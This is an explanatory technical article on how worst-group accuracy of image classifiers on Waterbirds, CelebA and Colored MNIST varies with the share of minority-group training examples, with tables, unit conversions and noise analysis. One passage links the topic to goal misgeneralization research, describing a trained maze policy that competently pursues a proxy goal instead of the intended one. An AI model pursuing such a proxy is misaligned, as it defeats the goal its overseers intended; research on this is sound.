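# How worst-group accuracy depends on the minority-group fraction: Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST

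## What are the minority fraction and worst-group accuracy, and how are they varied?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that learns to label pictures by training on many pictures with known labels. Training favours any pattern that predicts those labels, and the easiest pattern often lies outside the object of interest. Most photographs of waterbirds show water, so a network can do well on them by detecting water. The same network may mislabel a gull photographed on land, in front of trees, as a landbird. Machine-learning researchers call the link between water and waterbirds a spurious correlation. Since 2019 they have run many experiments on how the share of exceptions in the training data, such as gulls on land, affects a network's accuracy on those exceptions.

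The bird is the *core feature*, the part of the input that determines the label. The background is the *spurious feature*, which agrees with the label in most training pictures but does not determine it. A *group* consists of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. The background agrees with the label in the majority groups but not in the minority groups. The *minority fraction* is the share of training examples in minority groups, counted over the classes that the correlation affects. A plot of accuracy against this fraction, with the rest of the training set-up held fixed, is a *dose-response curve*.

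### Two kinds of accuracy

Standard training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the network parameters θ that minimize the average loss over the training set, where the loss ℓ is a numerical penalty for a wrong or hesitant answer. Every example has equal weight. If the correlation affects all classes and m is the minority fraction, the average splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)=(1-m)\,L_{\text{majority}}(\theta)+m\,L_{\text{minority}}(\theta)$$

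A network that classifies images by background alone incurs loss only from the second term, which has a weight of 0.05 when the minority fraction is 5%.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) computed test accuracy separately for each group and took the lowest figure, called *worst-group accuracy* (WGA). *Average accuracy* is accuracy over a whole test set, and it depends heavily on how much weight each group gets.

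A classifier that identifies the background perfectly and ignores the bird has a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Its average accuracy is 50% if the four groups count equally, but 95% if they are weighted by their share of a training set with a 5% minority fraction. Sagawa and colleagues weighted the average by training proportions for Waterbirds. Under standard training, their network reached 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy, so the average alone would not have revealed how poorly it did on the worst group.

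### Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs in one existing collection and pasting them onto scenery from another. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of each class appears on the matching background and 5% on the other.

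CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. The task is to classify whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender as annotated in the dataset. The group imbalance was already present in the collected photos. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, list the group counts for Waterbirds and CelebA and also note that some Waterbirds labels are wrong.

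| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,225 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water (minority) | 184 | 3.8% | 2,225 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land (minority) | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 |
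| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond man (minority) | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 |

The two Waterbirds minority groups make up 240 of 4,795 training images, or 5.0%. The fraction is nearly the same in each class: 184 of 3,682 landbirds and 56 of 1,113 waterbirds. But because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, a land background predicts the class more reliably than a water background does. Landbirds appear in 98.4% of training images with a land background, while waterbirds appear in only 85.2% of those with a water background. Waterbirds on land are the smallest group, and their background is also the one that more strongly predicts the wrong class.

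Unlike the training set, the Waterbirds test set has half the birds in each class on land and half on water, which gives a steadier estimate for the rare groups. Average accuracies from different papers may therefore differ depending on whether they weight groups by their training proportions or count correct test images. A classifier that is right about everything except waterbirds on land scores 98.8% by the first method and 88.8% by the second.

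In CelebA, the minority fraction is the share of blond people who are men, which is 5.7% in the training set (1,387 of 24,267). Blond men are also 2.0% of men and 0.85% of the whole training set, but the share of blond people is the relevant figure because only the blond class is strongly correlated with gender, as *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2023) states. People who are not blond are 52% women and 48% men. Knowing that someone is a woman is not enough to predict blond hair either, since three quarters of the women in the training set are not blond. The shortcut available to a model is to classify every man as not blond, which is correct for 98% of men and wrong only for the 1,387 blond men.

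*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless treats CelebA as if it mirrored Waterbirds, counting both blond men and non-blond women as "bias-conflicting", its term for minority examples. By that count, the minority would be 73,016 images, or 45% of the training set, and a dataset known for its imbalance would look nearly balanced. The number of minority groups may itself affect performance. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), networks tended to score higher, averaged over groups, when training sets had one minority group instead of two. But the correlation was also weaker in the sets with one minority group, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of groups.

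### Two datasets called Colored MNIST

MNIST is a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Colored MNIST adds colour as the spurious feature. The name refers to at least two designs, and their results are not interchangeable.

The first version of Colored MNIST has two colours and two classes, digits 0 to 4 and digits 5 to 9. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) flips each label with probability 0.25, then chooses a colour that agrees with the resulting label, except with probability 0.2 in one part of the training data and 0.1 in the other. These exceptions are the minority, so they make up 20% of one part and 10% of the other. In the test data, colour disagrees with the label with probability 0.9.

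Because some labels in Colored MNIST are flipped, a classifier that recognizes every digit can reach only 75% accuracy, while one that uses only colour reaches 80% and 90% on the two parts of the training data. Colour therefore predicts the training labels better than the digit does. On Waterbirds, by contrast, a network that classified every bird by its shape would lose accuracy only on the mislabelled images.

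*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) uses the second design, with ten digits, ten colours and no flipped labels. Each digit has its own colour. Between 95% and 99.5% of the images have their digit's colour, and the rest have one of the other nine. The training set always has 60,000 images, so the number of exceptions ranges from 3,000 down to 300.

With ten digits and ten colours there are 100 groups, 90 of them minority groups. At the 99.5% setting, each minority group has about three images on average. Nam and colleagues tested on a set with equal numbers of every combination of digit and colour, and also on the minority groups alone. A classifier that used only colour would score 10% on the first set and 0% on the second. Neither score is a worst-group accuracy, because both are averages over many groups and can hide low accuracy in one of them, although the minority-group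 score comes closer.

*Learning Not to Learn* (2018) used an earlier, ten-colour version of Colored MNIST and set the strength of the bias by varying the spread of shades around each digit's mean colour, with a narrower spread giving a stronger bias. Because that version has no fixed share of exceptions, its results can't be plotted against minority fraction. More recently, Jo and colleagues removed the label noise from a two-colour version and trained at minority fractions of 20%, 10%, 5% and 1%.

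### Changing the fraction

Plotting worst-group accuracy against the minority fraction requires several training sets with different fractions. The fraction is the number of minority examples divided by the total number of examples, so an experimenter can raise it only by adding minority examples, removing majority examples, or doing both. Adding minority examples also makes the training set larger, removing majority examples makes it smaller, and doing both changes the size of both groups.

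One way to vary the minority fraction is to replace majority examples with minority ones and keep the total constant, as in ten-colour MNIST. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) did this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, using a simulation with 3,000 artificial data points. Replacement is easy when experimenters make the images, because they can recolour a digit or give a bird a new background. Keeping the total constant rules out dataset size as an explanation for changes in worst-group accuracy, but it doesn't separate the effect of the minority fraction from the effect of the number of minority examples, because the two rise together. For example, raising the fraction from 0.5% to 5% in ten-colour MNIST multiplies the number of minority examples by ten and removes only 4.5% of the majority.

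When photographs can't be remade, the natural way to vary the minority fraction is to delete minority examples and leave the majority alone. Ghaznavi and colleagues built six versions of Waterbirds this way, each with about 865 images in each majority group. The two minority groups together shrink from 733 images to 90 in the 95% version, 17 in the 99% version and finally none. The total falls from 2,470 to 1,730, so the versions with fewer minority examples are also smaller. The 95% version has the same 5% minority fraction as the original Waterbirds, but it has fewer than half as many images and equal numbers of the two kinds of bird, so two results at "5%" can come from quite different training sets.

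The minority fraction can also be varied by adding minority images while the majority groups stay fixed. *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (2023) keeps each majority group of a modified Waterbirds at 1,800 images and increases each minority group from 200 to 800. This raises the minority fraction from 10% to 31% and the training set size from 4,000 to 5,200 images.

The number of blond men in CelebA limits how large the minority group can be. Ghaznavi and colleagues list 7,825 blond men in the training data of their 70% version, 4,565 at 80% and 2,028 at 90%. But by LaBonte and colleagues' counts, CelebA has only 1,749 blond men across its training, validation and test sets. Either the three versions contain repeated images or the listed counts are targets that the data could not meet. In both cases, the 70% end of the curve has fewer distinct minority images than listed,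 so a flat stretch there would be weak evidence that extra minority examples stop helping. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) instead limits some of its curves to the minority proportions that the available images allow.

The remaining option is to delete majority examples, which raises the minority fraction while keeping the number of minority examples constant. Deleting until every group is as small as the smallest is called subsampling, which Sagawa and colleagues also tested in 2020. Deleting majority examples can help separate the effect of the fraction from that of the number, but full subsampling discards most of the data. Balancing all four Waterbirds groups leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images, under 5% of the original, and balancing CelebA leaves 5,548 of 162,770.

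The amount of training can change as well. Networks learn in steps, each on a batch of images. With batches of 128, one pass through the full Waterbirds training set takes 38 steps, compared with two for the balanced subset. Keeping the number of passes fixed therefore cuts the number of steps by a factor of 19.

Generated images may ease some of these limits. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) adds as many synthetic images as the dataset has real ones, targeting the kinds of image that are scarce in it. It finds those kinds by automatic clustering, without group labels, so it does not set the minority fraction to a chosen value. This makes it more suitable for improving worst-group accuracy than for measuring how that accuracy changes with the minority fraction.

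### Converting between units

Papers express the minority fraction in several ways, sometimes within one article. For instance, *CosFairNet* (Dwivedi, Kumari and Kurmi, 2024) describes its versions of Colored MNIST both by a "bias-conflicting ratio" and by a "bias ratio", such as 95%, which is the share of bias-aligned examples.

| Expression | What it measures | Minority fraction |
|---|---|---:|
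| "95% correlation" or "95% bias-aligned" | Majority ÷ all examples | 5.0% |
| "Bias-conflicting ratio 5%" | Minority ÷ all examples | 5.0% |
| "Group ratio 0.05" | Minority ÷ majority | 4.8% |
| "Group ratio 0.5" | Minority ÷ majority | 33.3% |
| "Majority fraction 0.9" | Majority ÷ all examples | 10.0% |
| "Colour flipped with probability 0.2" | Chance that colour and label disagree | 20.0% |

A group ratio r corresponds to a minority fraction of r/(1 + r). The two are nearly equal when the minority is small but differ substantially near balance, where a ratio of 1 means a fraction of 50%. A "95% correlation" means that the label and background agree in 95% of examples, which gives a correlation coefficient of 0.90 when the two labels are equally common and so are the two backgrounds.

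Even after conversion, the same minority fraction can correspond to correlations of different strengths. Colour stops being informative at a minority fraction of 50% with two colours but at 90% with ten, because a colour chosen at random from ten still matches its digit one time in ten.

### The link to goal misgeneralization

These curves also interest researchers who study goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues a proxy that matched the intended goal in training. Only minority examples distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, because majority examples fit both. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a simulated mouse that is rewarded for reaching cheese, which is in the top left corner of most training mazes. The share of mazes with the cheese elsewhere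 corresponds to the minority fraction. They proved that a policy of always heading for the corner can pass as well trained if this share is no larger than the shortfall from a perfect score that training tolerates. In their experiments, standard training produced the intended behaviour only once situations that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal made up about 10% of the training mazes in two environments, and about 1% in a third.

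## How does worst-group accuracy change on Waterbirds and CelebA under standard training?

Under standard training, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA falls slowly as the minority fraction drops from 30% to 5%, and much faster below 5%. The fullest measurements come from Ghaznavi and colleagues, who trained networks on six versions of each dataset. They were mainly studying a way to refit a network's last layer, and used standard training as a baseline.

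| Minority fraction | Waterbirds minority images | Waterbirds WGA | Waterbirds average | CelebA blond men | CelebA WGA | CelebA average |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 733 | 84.42 | 93.13 | 7,825* | 62.22 | 93.56 |
| 20% | 416 | 83.42 | 90.97 | 4,565* | 62.22 | 92.81 |
| 10% | 200 | 76.36 | 88.06 | 2,028* | 61.11 | 92.65 |
| 5% | 90 | 71.31 | 85.57 | 961 | 57.22 | 93.28 |
| 1% | 17 | 48.74 | 75.73 | 184 | 45.56 | 93.33 |
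| 0% | 0 | 30.33 | 66.83 | 0 | 40.00 | 93.16 |

*More than the number of blond men in the whole dataset.

As the minority fraction drops from 30% to 0%, worst-group accuracy falls by 54 points on Waterbirds and 22 on CelebA. The curves have a similar shape, with about three quarters of each fall occurring below a minority fraction of 5% (41 points on Waterbirds and 17 on CelebA).

Worst-group accuracy stays above zero on both datasets, even with no minority images in training. A network that used only the background would misclassify every waterbird on land, but the Waterbirds network trained without minority images still classified at least 30% of each minority group correctly. The bird and the background predicted the label equally well in its training set, and the network evidently learned something about both.

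On CelebA, gender alone predicts the labels poorly. In the training set without blond men, a third of the women are not blond, so labelling every woman blond and every man not blond would be correct for only 74% of the images. To do better, the network has to learn something about hair colour, which may be why it still classifies 40% of blond men as blond.

### Why the average falls on one dataset only

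Average accuracy drops by 26 points on Waterbirds but stays within one point of 93% on CelebA. The difference comes from the test sets. Minority groups make up half of the Waterbirds test images, so if both minority groups lost 54 points and the majority groups lost nothing, the average would fall by 27 points, close to the observed 26. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes the same even split in the validation set, which researchers use to choose training settings.

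Blond men, by contrast, are 180 of the 19,962 CelebA test images, or 0.9%. The fall in their accuracy from 62% to 40% means 40 more mistakes, which lowers the average by 0.2 points. This explanation assumes that every test image counts equally. The CelebA average is above 85%, which would be impossible if the four groups counted equally and one was at 40%.

### A cliff or a steady decline?

The steepness of the curves depends on how one measures a change in the minority fraction. One measure is the accuracy lost for each percentage point removed. Another is the accuracy lost each time the fraction halves. If A(m) is the worst-group accuracy at minority fraction m, the loss per halving between a larger fraction m₁ and a smaller one m₂ is:

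$$\frac{A(m_1)-A(m_2)}{\log_2(m_1/m_2)}$$

| Change in minority fraction | Waterbirds, per percentage point | Waterbirds, per halving | CelebA, per percentage point | CelebA, per halving |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% to 20% | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 20% to 10% | 0.7 | 7.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 10% to 5% | 1.0 | 5.1 | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| 5% to 1% | 5.6 | 9.7 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| 1% to 0% | 18.4 | not defined | 5.6 | not defined |

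On a linear axis, the Waterbirds curve looks nearly flat and then drops steeply as the minority-group fraction approaches zero. Losing the last percentage point of that fraction lowers accuracy about 180 times as much as losing a percentage point between 30% and 20%. On a logarithmic axis, which gives every halving the same width, most of the steep drop disappears. Between 20% and 1%, each halving lowers accuracy by 5 to 10 points.

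A straight line on the logarithmic axis fits this part of the Waterbirds curve fairly well. A line from the result at 20% to the result at 1% falls 8 points each time the minority fraction halves. It predicts 75.4% accuracy at a fraction of 10% and 67.4% at 5%, while the measured values are 76.4% and 71.3%. Accuracy on CelebA falls less per halving, and the curve steepens gradually as the fraction shrinks. Interpolating on the logarithmic axis puts the midpoint of the total fall at a minority fraction of about 2% for both datasets.

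The straight line cannot continue down to a minority fraction of zero, because a logarithmic axis has no zero. If worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds kept falling by 9.7 points per halving below 1%, it would reach 30.3%, the accuracy measured with no minority images, at a fraction of about 0.27%, or roughly five of 1,735 training images. The decline presumably levels off somewhere in this region, but none of the six versions has between 1 and 16 minority images.

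The data include no minority-group fractions between 5% and 1%, where worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds falls by 22.6 points. A sudden drop at 2% and a gradual decline would produce the same two endpoints, so the data show where most of the loss occurs but not whether there is a threshold.

### What else differed between the six versions

Ghaznavi and colleagues started with ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, which had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Such a network can already detect many visual features before it is trained on Waterbirds, so one that starts from random weights might produce a different curve.

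Both training sets also shrink by 30% in total as the minority fraction falls, but mostly in the flat part of the curves. They shrink by only 5% between fractions of 5% and 0%, so their total size is unlikely to explain much of the steep part.

The two classes are the same size in every version, so the CelebA results are hard to compare with those for the original dataset, in which only 15% of people are blond. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) reports a worst-group accuracy of 47.7% on the original, where the minority fraction is 5.7%. Worst-group accuracy on the balanced version is 57.2%, even though the minority fraction is slightly smaller, at 5%.

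Class balance is a likely reason for the higher score. When most people in the training set are not blond, a network is right more often if it predicts "not blond" for ambiguous images. In a simplified linear model, *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows that if a share π of examples belongs to the rarer class, the model's score shifts against that class by |log(π/(1 − π))|. For CelebA, where 15% of people are blond, the shift is about 1.7. It affects blond men, who are also at a disadvantage because they are rare among blond people.

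The CelebA versions at 30%, 20% and 10% are listed with more blond men than the dataset can supply. CelebA has 1,749 blond men, and 180 of them are in the test set, so at most 1,569 were available for training. Each version has 18,260 blond women, so without repeated images the minority fraction could be at most 7.9%. The CelebA curve may therefore be flat across these versions because images were repeated or because the true fractions were nearly equal, and it is informative mainly at 5%, 1% and 0%.

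### The same fractions in other set-ups

Experiments on Waterbirds without minority images found fairly similar worst-group accuracies under standard training: 33.4% in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), 38.4% in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), and 30.3% in the six-version experiment. The 2026 paper also measured 74.9% with the minority groups present, so removing them lowered accuracy by 41.5 points. Ghaznavi and colleagues' networks lost nearly the same amount, 41.0 points, when the minority fraction fell from 5% to 0%.

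Results at a 5% minority fraction vary much more. *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (2022) gives 63.7% for plain standard training and 80.7% on the same dataset with data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images to add variety.

| Standard training on Waterbirds | WGA at 5% | WGA at 0% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sagawa and colleagues (2019) | 60.0 | – |
| Jo and colleagues | 62.6 ± 0.3 | – |
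| *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness*, plain | 63.7 ± 1.9 | – |
| Ghaznavi and colleagues, balanced classes | 71.3 | 30.3 |
| *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* | 74.9 ± 3.3 | 33.4 ± 4.4 |
| *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness*, with data augmentation | 80.7 ± 1.1 | – |
| *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* | – | 38.4 |

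The results at 5% span 21 points, nearly as much as the 22.6 points that one set-up lost between 5% and 1%. A curve assembled from different papers could therefore show a false sharp drop or hide a real one. Comparing results from a single set-up is much safer.

### How much of the shape is noise?

Worst-group accuracy often rests on few test images. If a network's true accuracy on a group is p and the test set has n images from that group, the standard error of the measured accuracy is:

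$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of accuracy for the 180 blond men in the CelebA test set is about 3.7 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 7 points in each direction.

The CelebA results correspond exactly to 112, 112, 110, 103, 82 and 72 correct answers out of 180. An average over several runs usually wouldn't match a whole number of correct answers, so each result probably comes from a single run. Ghaznavi and colleagues give no measure of spread. When the minority fraction drops from 30% to 5%, accuracy falls by five points, or nine fewer men classified correctly. The drop from 1% to 0% results in ten fewer.

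If each test had used a fresh sample of men, the difference between two results would have a standard error of about 5 points. By that measure, the 22-point fall over the whole curve is clearly distinguishable from sampling error, the 12-point fall from 5% to 1% is just large enough to be, and the smaller steps are not. But every test uses the same men, so some of the sampling error cancels out when comparing two results. The calculation also leaves out chance differences between training runs.

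On Waterbirds, those training differences matter more than the size of the test set. The test set has 642 waterbirds on land, which gives a standard error of 2 points when accuracy is near 50%. It probably has 2,255 landbirds on water, for a standard error of about 1 point. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte et al., 2025) lists 2,225, as does the earlier table of group counts, but the training, validation and test images add up to the 11,788 photographs in the original bird collection only if the test set has 2,255 landbirds on each background.

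Training runs on Waterbirds can differ by several points. The ±3.3 points in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* is a rough guide to the spread at 5%. If two single runs each varied that much, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of 4.7 points, so the 5-point fall between 10% and 5% could be largely chance. The falls of 22.6 and 18.4 points at minority fractions below 5% are too large to be mostly chance.

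Taking the lowest of several noisy accuracies also biases the result downward. Suppose a network is equally good on two groups, and each measured accuracy varies independently with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. The lower of the two will be 1.9 points below the true value on average. The bias grows to 2.6 points if one group gains whenever the other loses. This can happen on Waterbirds, because a network that predicts "landbird" more often does better on landbirds over water and worse on waterbirds over land. Averaging worst-group accuracy over more runs does not remove the bias. The bias is smaller on CelebA, since blond men score far below the other groups.

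On Waterbirds, the worst group also seems to change with the minority fraction. The result at 30% matches 542 correct answers out of 642, so the worst group there is probably waterbirds on land. The results at 10%, 5%, 1% and 0% match whole numbers of correct answers out of 2,255 but not out of 642, so the worst group at those fractions is probably landbirds on water. This is less surprising in the balanced versions, where the two minority groups are almost equally large, than it would be in the original Waterbirds, where waterbirds on land are by far the smallest group.

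### Wrong labels in Waterbirds

Some birds labelled as waterbirds are landbirds. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) discovered the errors in *MaskTune* and attributed them to species with similar names. Jo and colleagues count three affected species. The original bird collection has about 59 photographs of each of its 200 species, so roughly 180 of the 2,663 images labelled as waterbirds are mislabelled, or one in fifteen.

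If the label errors are spread evenly, a classifier that identified every bird correctly would score only about 93% on waterbirds over land. A trained network could score higher by learning the wrong label for the affected species, since its training data contains the same errors. The errors should matter most at the upper end of the dose-response curve, where the network makes few other mistakes. They may help explain why waterbirds on land appear to be the worst group at a minority fraction of 30%, and why the curve is so flat there.

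Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues corrected the labels and removed by hand the images whose background photographs already contained birds, because an image labelled "landbird" could also show a waterbird. Standard training then reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, which they compared with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues had reported.

That 21-point gain probably overstates the effect of the corrections, because the two results used different training procedures. With the original labels, data augmentation alone raised worst-group accuracy under standard training to 80.7% in *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness*. A fair estimate would need the same training procedure on both the original and the corrected images.

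Jo and colleagues made such a comparison for group DRO, which concentrates training on whichever group currently does worst. Correcting the labels of the three species raised its worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 94.1%. They had discovered the need for a correction when group DRO scored higher, at 91.7%, on a version of Waterbirds that should have been harder than the original. In that version, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds at test time. With corrected labels, the original was the easier test, as expected. The 3.5-point gain is a better guide to the size of the label problem, although the gain might differ under standard training.

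### A sweep with constant dataset size

Hill and colleagues avoided several weaknesses of the six-version experiment by keeping the total number of training images constant, balancing the classes and repeating each run with three random seeds. Their group ratios of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 correspond to minority fractions of 4.8%, 9.1%, 16.7%, 33.3% and 50%. They used a pretrained ResNet-50 and found matching results with Swin-Tiny, a network of similar size but different design.

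They published the results only as plots, so their slopes cannot be compared precisely with those above. Of the four datasets they tested, they single out only MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, as one where worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. The other three showed no comparable decline.

The sweep stops at 4.8%, where the curves of Ghaznavi and colleagues become steep. It can therefore test the flatter part of the Waterbirds curve but not the part below 5%, where most of the drop in worst-group accuracy occurs.

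Keeping the total constant also limits the size of the training set, because a Waterbirds set with four equal groups can hold at most 224 different images. With the same total at a ratio of 0.05, each minority group has about five images, compared with 45 in the balanced Waterbirds version with a 5% minority fraction. Two points at nearly the same fraction can therefore differ ninefold in the number of minority examples.

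A different problem with the CelebA curve is that it may not show the effect of a correlation between gender and hair colour. Hill and colleagues treat the smaller group in each class as a minority, which makes non-blond men a minority as well as blond men. According to their description, they set the same group ratio in both classes. At a ratio of 0.05, there would be 20 women for every man among both blond and non-blond people, so gender would not help to predict hair colour. The curve would then show what happens when a training set contains few men.

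### One-sided and symmetric correlations

The correlation affects both classes in Waterbirds but only the blond class in CelebA. This difference might explain why accuracy falls less on CelebA than on Waterbirds as minority examples become rare, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for a direct comparison to show whether it does.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested both arrangements on the same images. In the symmetric versions, 2% of each class were exceptions, while the one-sided versions had 2% exceptions in one class and an even split in the other. The minority fraction, counted over the affected classes, was therefore 2% in both. Each training set had 800 images, with eight in each minority group. The researchers trained one ResNet-18, a smaller network, on each set from random initial weights.

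| Dataset | Spurious feature | WGA, symmetric | WGA, one-sided | Mean of groups, symmetric | Mean of groups, one-sided |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Squares (artificial images) | Background brightness | 1.8 | 12.0 | 51.1 | 68.1 |
| CelebA, smiling or not | Watermark | 7.3 | 1.0 | 51.3 | 59.4 |
| CelebA, blond or not | Gender | 38.2 | 40.6 | 72.7 | 76.2 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue samples) | Colour cast from the hospital | 9.2 | 42.1 | 55.3 | 75.4 |

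The mean of the four group accuracies was higher with a one-sided correlation on all four datasets, but the correlation was also weaker in those versions. A classifier that used only the spurious feature could label 98% of the training images correctly in the symmetric versions and 74% in the one-sided versions. The correlation coefficient between the spurious feature and the label was 0.96 in the symmetric versions and 0.55 in the one-sided versions. To do well in training on the one-sided versions, the network therefore has to learn more about the core feature.

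Worst-group accuracy was higher with a one-sided correlation on Squares and Camelyon17, but lower on the smiling task. For blond hair, 63 of 165 people were classified correctly in one case and 67 in the other, a difference of 2.4 points. Each result has a standard error of 3.8 points, so the experiment found no reliable difference for the group that matters most on CelebA.

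## Does Colored MNIST show a gradual fall or a step?

The answer depends on the version of Colored MNIST. In the two-colour design, the best possible classifier switches from colour to shape as the minority fraction rises past 25%, and its worst-group accuracy jumps from 0% to 75%. In the ten-colour design, the best possible classifier classifies every group correctly at any minority fraction above zero. In experiments with this design, worst-group accuracy still falls gradually as the fraction shrinks, because data are limited and networks learn some features more easily than others.

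### Where the step comes from

In the two-colour design of *Invariant Risk Minimization*, a quarter of the labels are wrong, so a digit's shape agrees with its recorded label in 75% of images. Colour agrees with the recorded label in a fraction 1 − m of images, where m is the minority fraction. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduced the task to two bits of input, one for shape and one for colour. The same simplification gives the ideal curve of worst-group accuracy against m.

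Let y be the recorded label, s the class that the shape indicates and c the class that the colour indicates, each coded as +1 or −1. Let η be the share of flipped labels. The two classes are about equally common. Once the label is fixed, shape and colour are independent, because the colour depends only on the label and a random draw. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the label are then the sum of one term for each cue:

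$$\log\frac{P(y=+1\mid s,c)}{P(y=-1\mid s,c)}=s\,\log\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}+c\,\log\frac{1-m}{m}$$

The best prediction is +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. With η = 0.25, the shape term has magnitude log 3 (about 1.10). The colour term has magnitude log 9 (about 2.20) at a minority fraction of 10% and log 4 (about 1.39) at 20%. If shape and colour indicate the same class, the prediction is that class. If they conflict, the prediction follows the larger term, which is colour below a minority fraction of 25% and shape above it.

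A classifier that always follows colour is wrong on every minority example, because the colour contradicts the recorded label. A classifier that follows shape is right 75% of the time in every group, because the flipped labels are spread evenly over both colours.

| Minority fraction | Probability that colour is right when the cues conflict | Ideal WGA | Ideal average (training proportions) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
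| 1% | 97% | 0% | 99% |
| 5% | 86% | 0% | 95% |
| 10% | 75% | 0% | 90% |
| 20% | 57% | 0% | 80% |
| 25% | 50% | 0% to 75% | 75% |
| 30% | 44% | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% | 75% |

Average accuracy falls smoothly from nearly 100% to 75% as the minority fraction rises to 25%, and then stays there. It has no jump because both classifiers get 75% of images right at that fraction, although the colour classifier makes all its errors in the minority groups.

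The probabilities in the table also change smoothly. The step appears only when a classifier turns a probability into a yes-or-no answer, because 51% and 99% then give the same prediction. For the original training data, where the minority fraction averages 15%, the best predictor that Kamath and colleagues calculated gives the colour's class a probability of only 65% when the cues conflict, but it still predicts that class every time.

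The two terms are equal when m = η, so the position of the step depends on the label noise. It is at 25% here because 25% of the labels are flipped. With 10% label noise it would be at 10%, and with none it would be at zero. Kamath and colleagues also analyzed a case with 10% label noise and minority fractions of 20% and 25% in the two parts of the training data. The best predictor in that case follows shape, even though the fractions are only 10 and 5 percentage points higher than the original 10% and 20%.

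### Balanced weights remove the step

Suppose that each minority example counts w times as much as a majority example in the training loss. The shape term stays the same, but the colour term becomes:

$$c\,\log\frac{1-m}{w\,m}$$

Weighting all groups equally means setting w = (1 − m)/m. The colour term is then log 1 = 0, so the best classifier uses shape alone. Its worst-group accuracy is 75% at every minority fraction above zero, with no step.

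Smaller weights still leave a step, but at a lower minority fraction. The step occurs at m = 1/(1 + 3w), where m is the minority fraction and w is the weight of a minority example relative to a majority one, so tripling the weight of minority examples moves the step from 25% to 10%. At a minority fraction of 1%, giving the groups equal total weight requires a factor of 99, but any factor above 33 makes the ideal classifier switch to shape.

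The switch lowers average accuracy because colour helps predict the flipped labels. At a minority fraction of 10%, the ideal average accuracy at training proportions falls from 90% to 75%.

This result assumes unlimited data. With few minority examples, large weights make the outcome depend heavily on a handful of images, some of which have wrong labels.

### How far real training rounds off the step

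*Invariant Risk Minimization* reports that standard training on the original two-colour data gave 87.4% accuracy on the training set and 17.1% on a test set where colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time. A classifier that used only colour would have scored 85% and 10%, respectively. Neither test figure is a worst-group accuracy, because the test set mixes majority and minority examples.

The group accuracies can be estimated from the mixture. If colour disagrees with the label in a share t of the test images, test accuracy is:

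$$A(t)=(1-t)\,A_{\text{majority}}+t\,A_{\text{minority}}$$

If the network recognized every digit, a score of 17.1% means that it followed colour in about 89% of the cases where colour and digit conflicted. Its accuracy would then be about 97% on majority examples and 8% on minority examples, compared with 100% and 0% for a network that always followed colour. Group accuracies of 97% and 8% would give only 84% on the training set, so the actual 87.4% suggests that the real network had also memorized some training labels.

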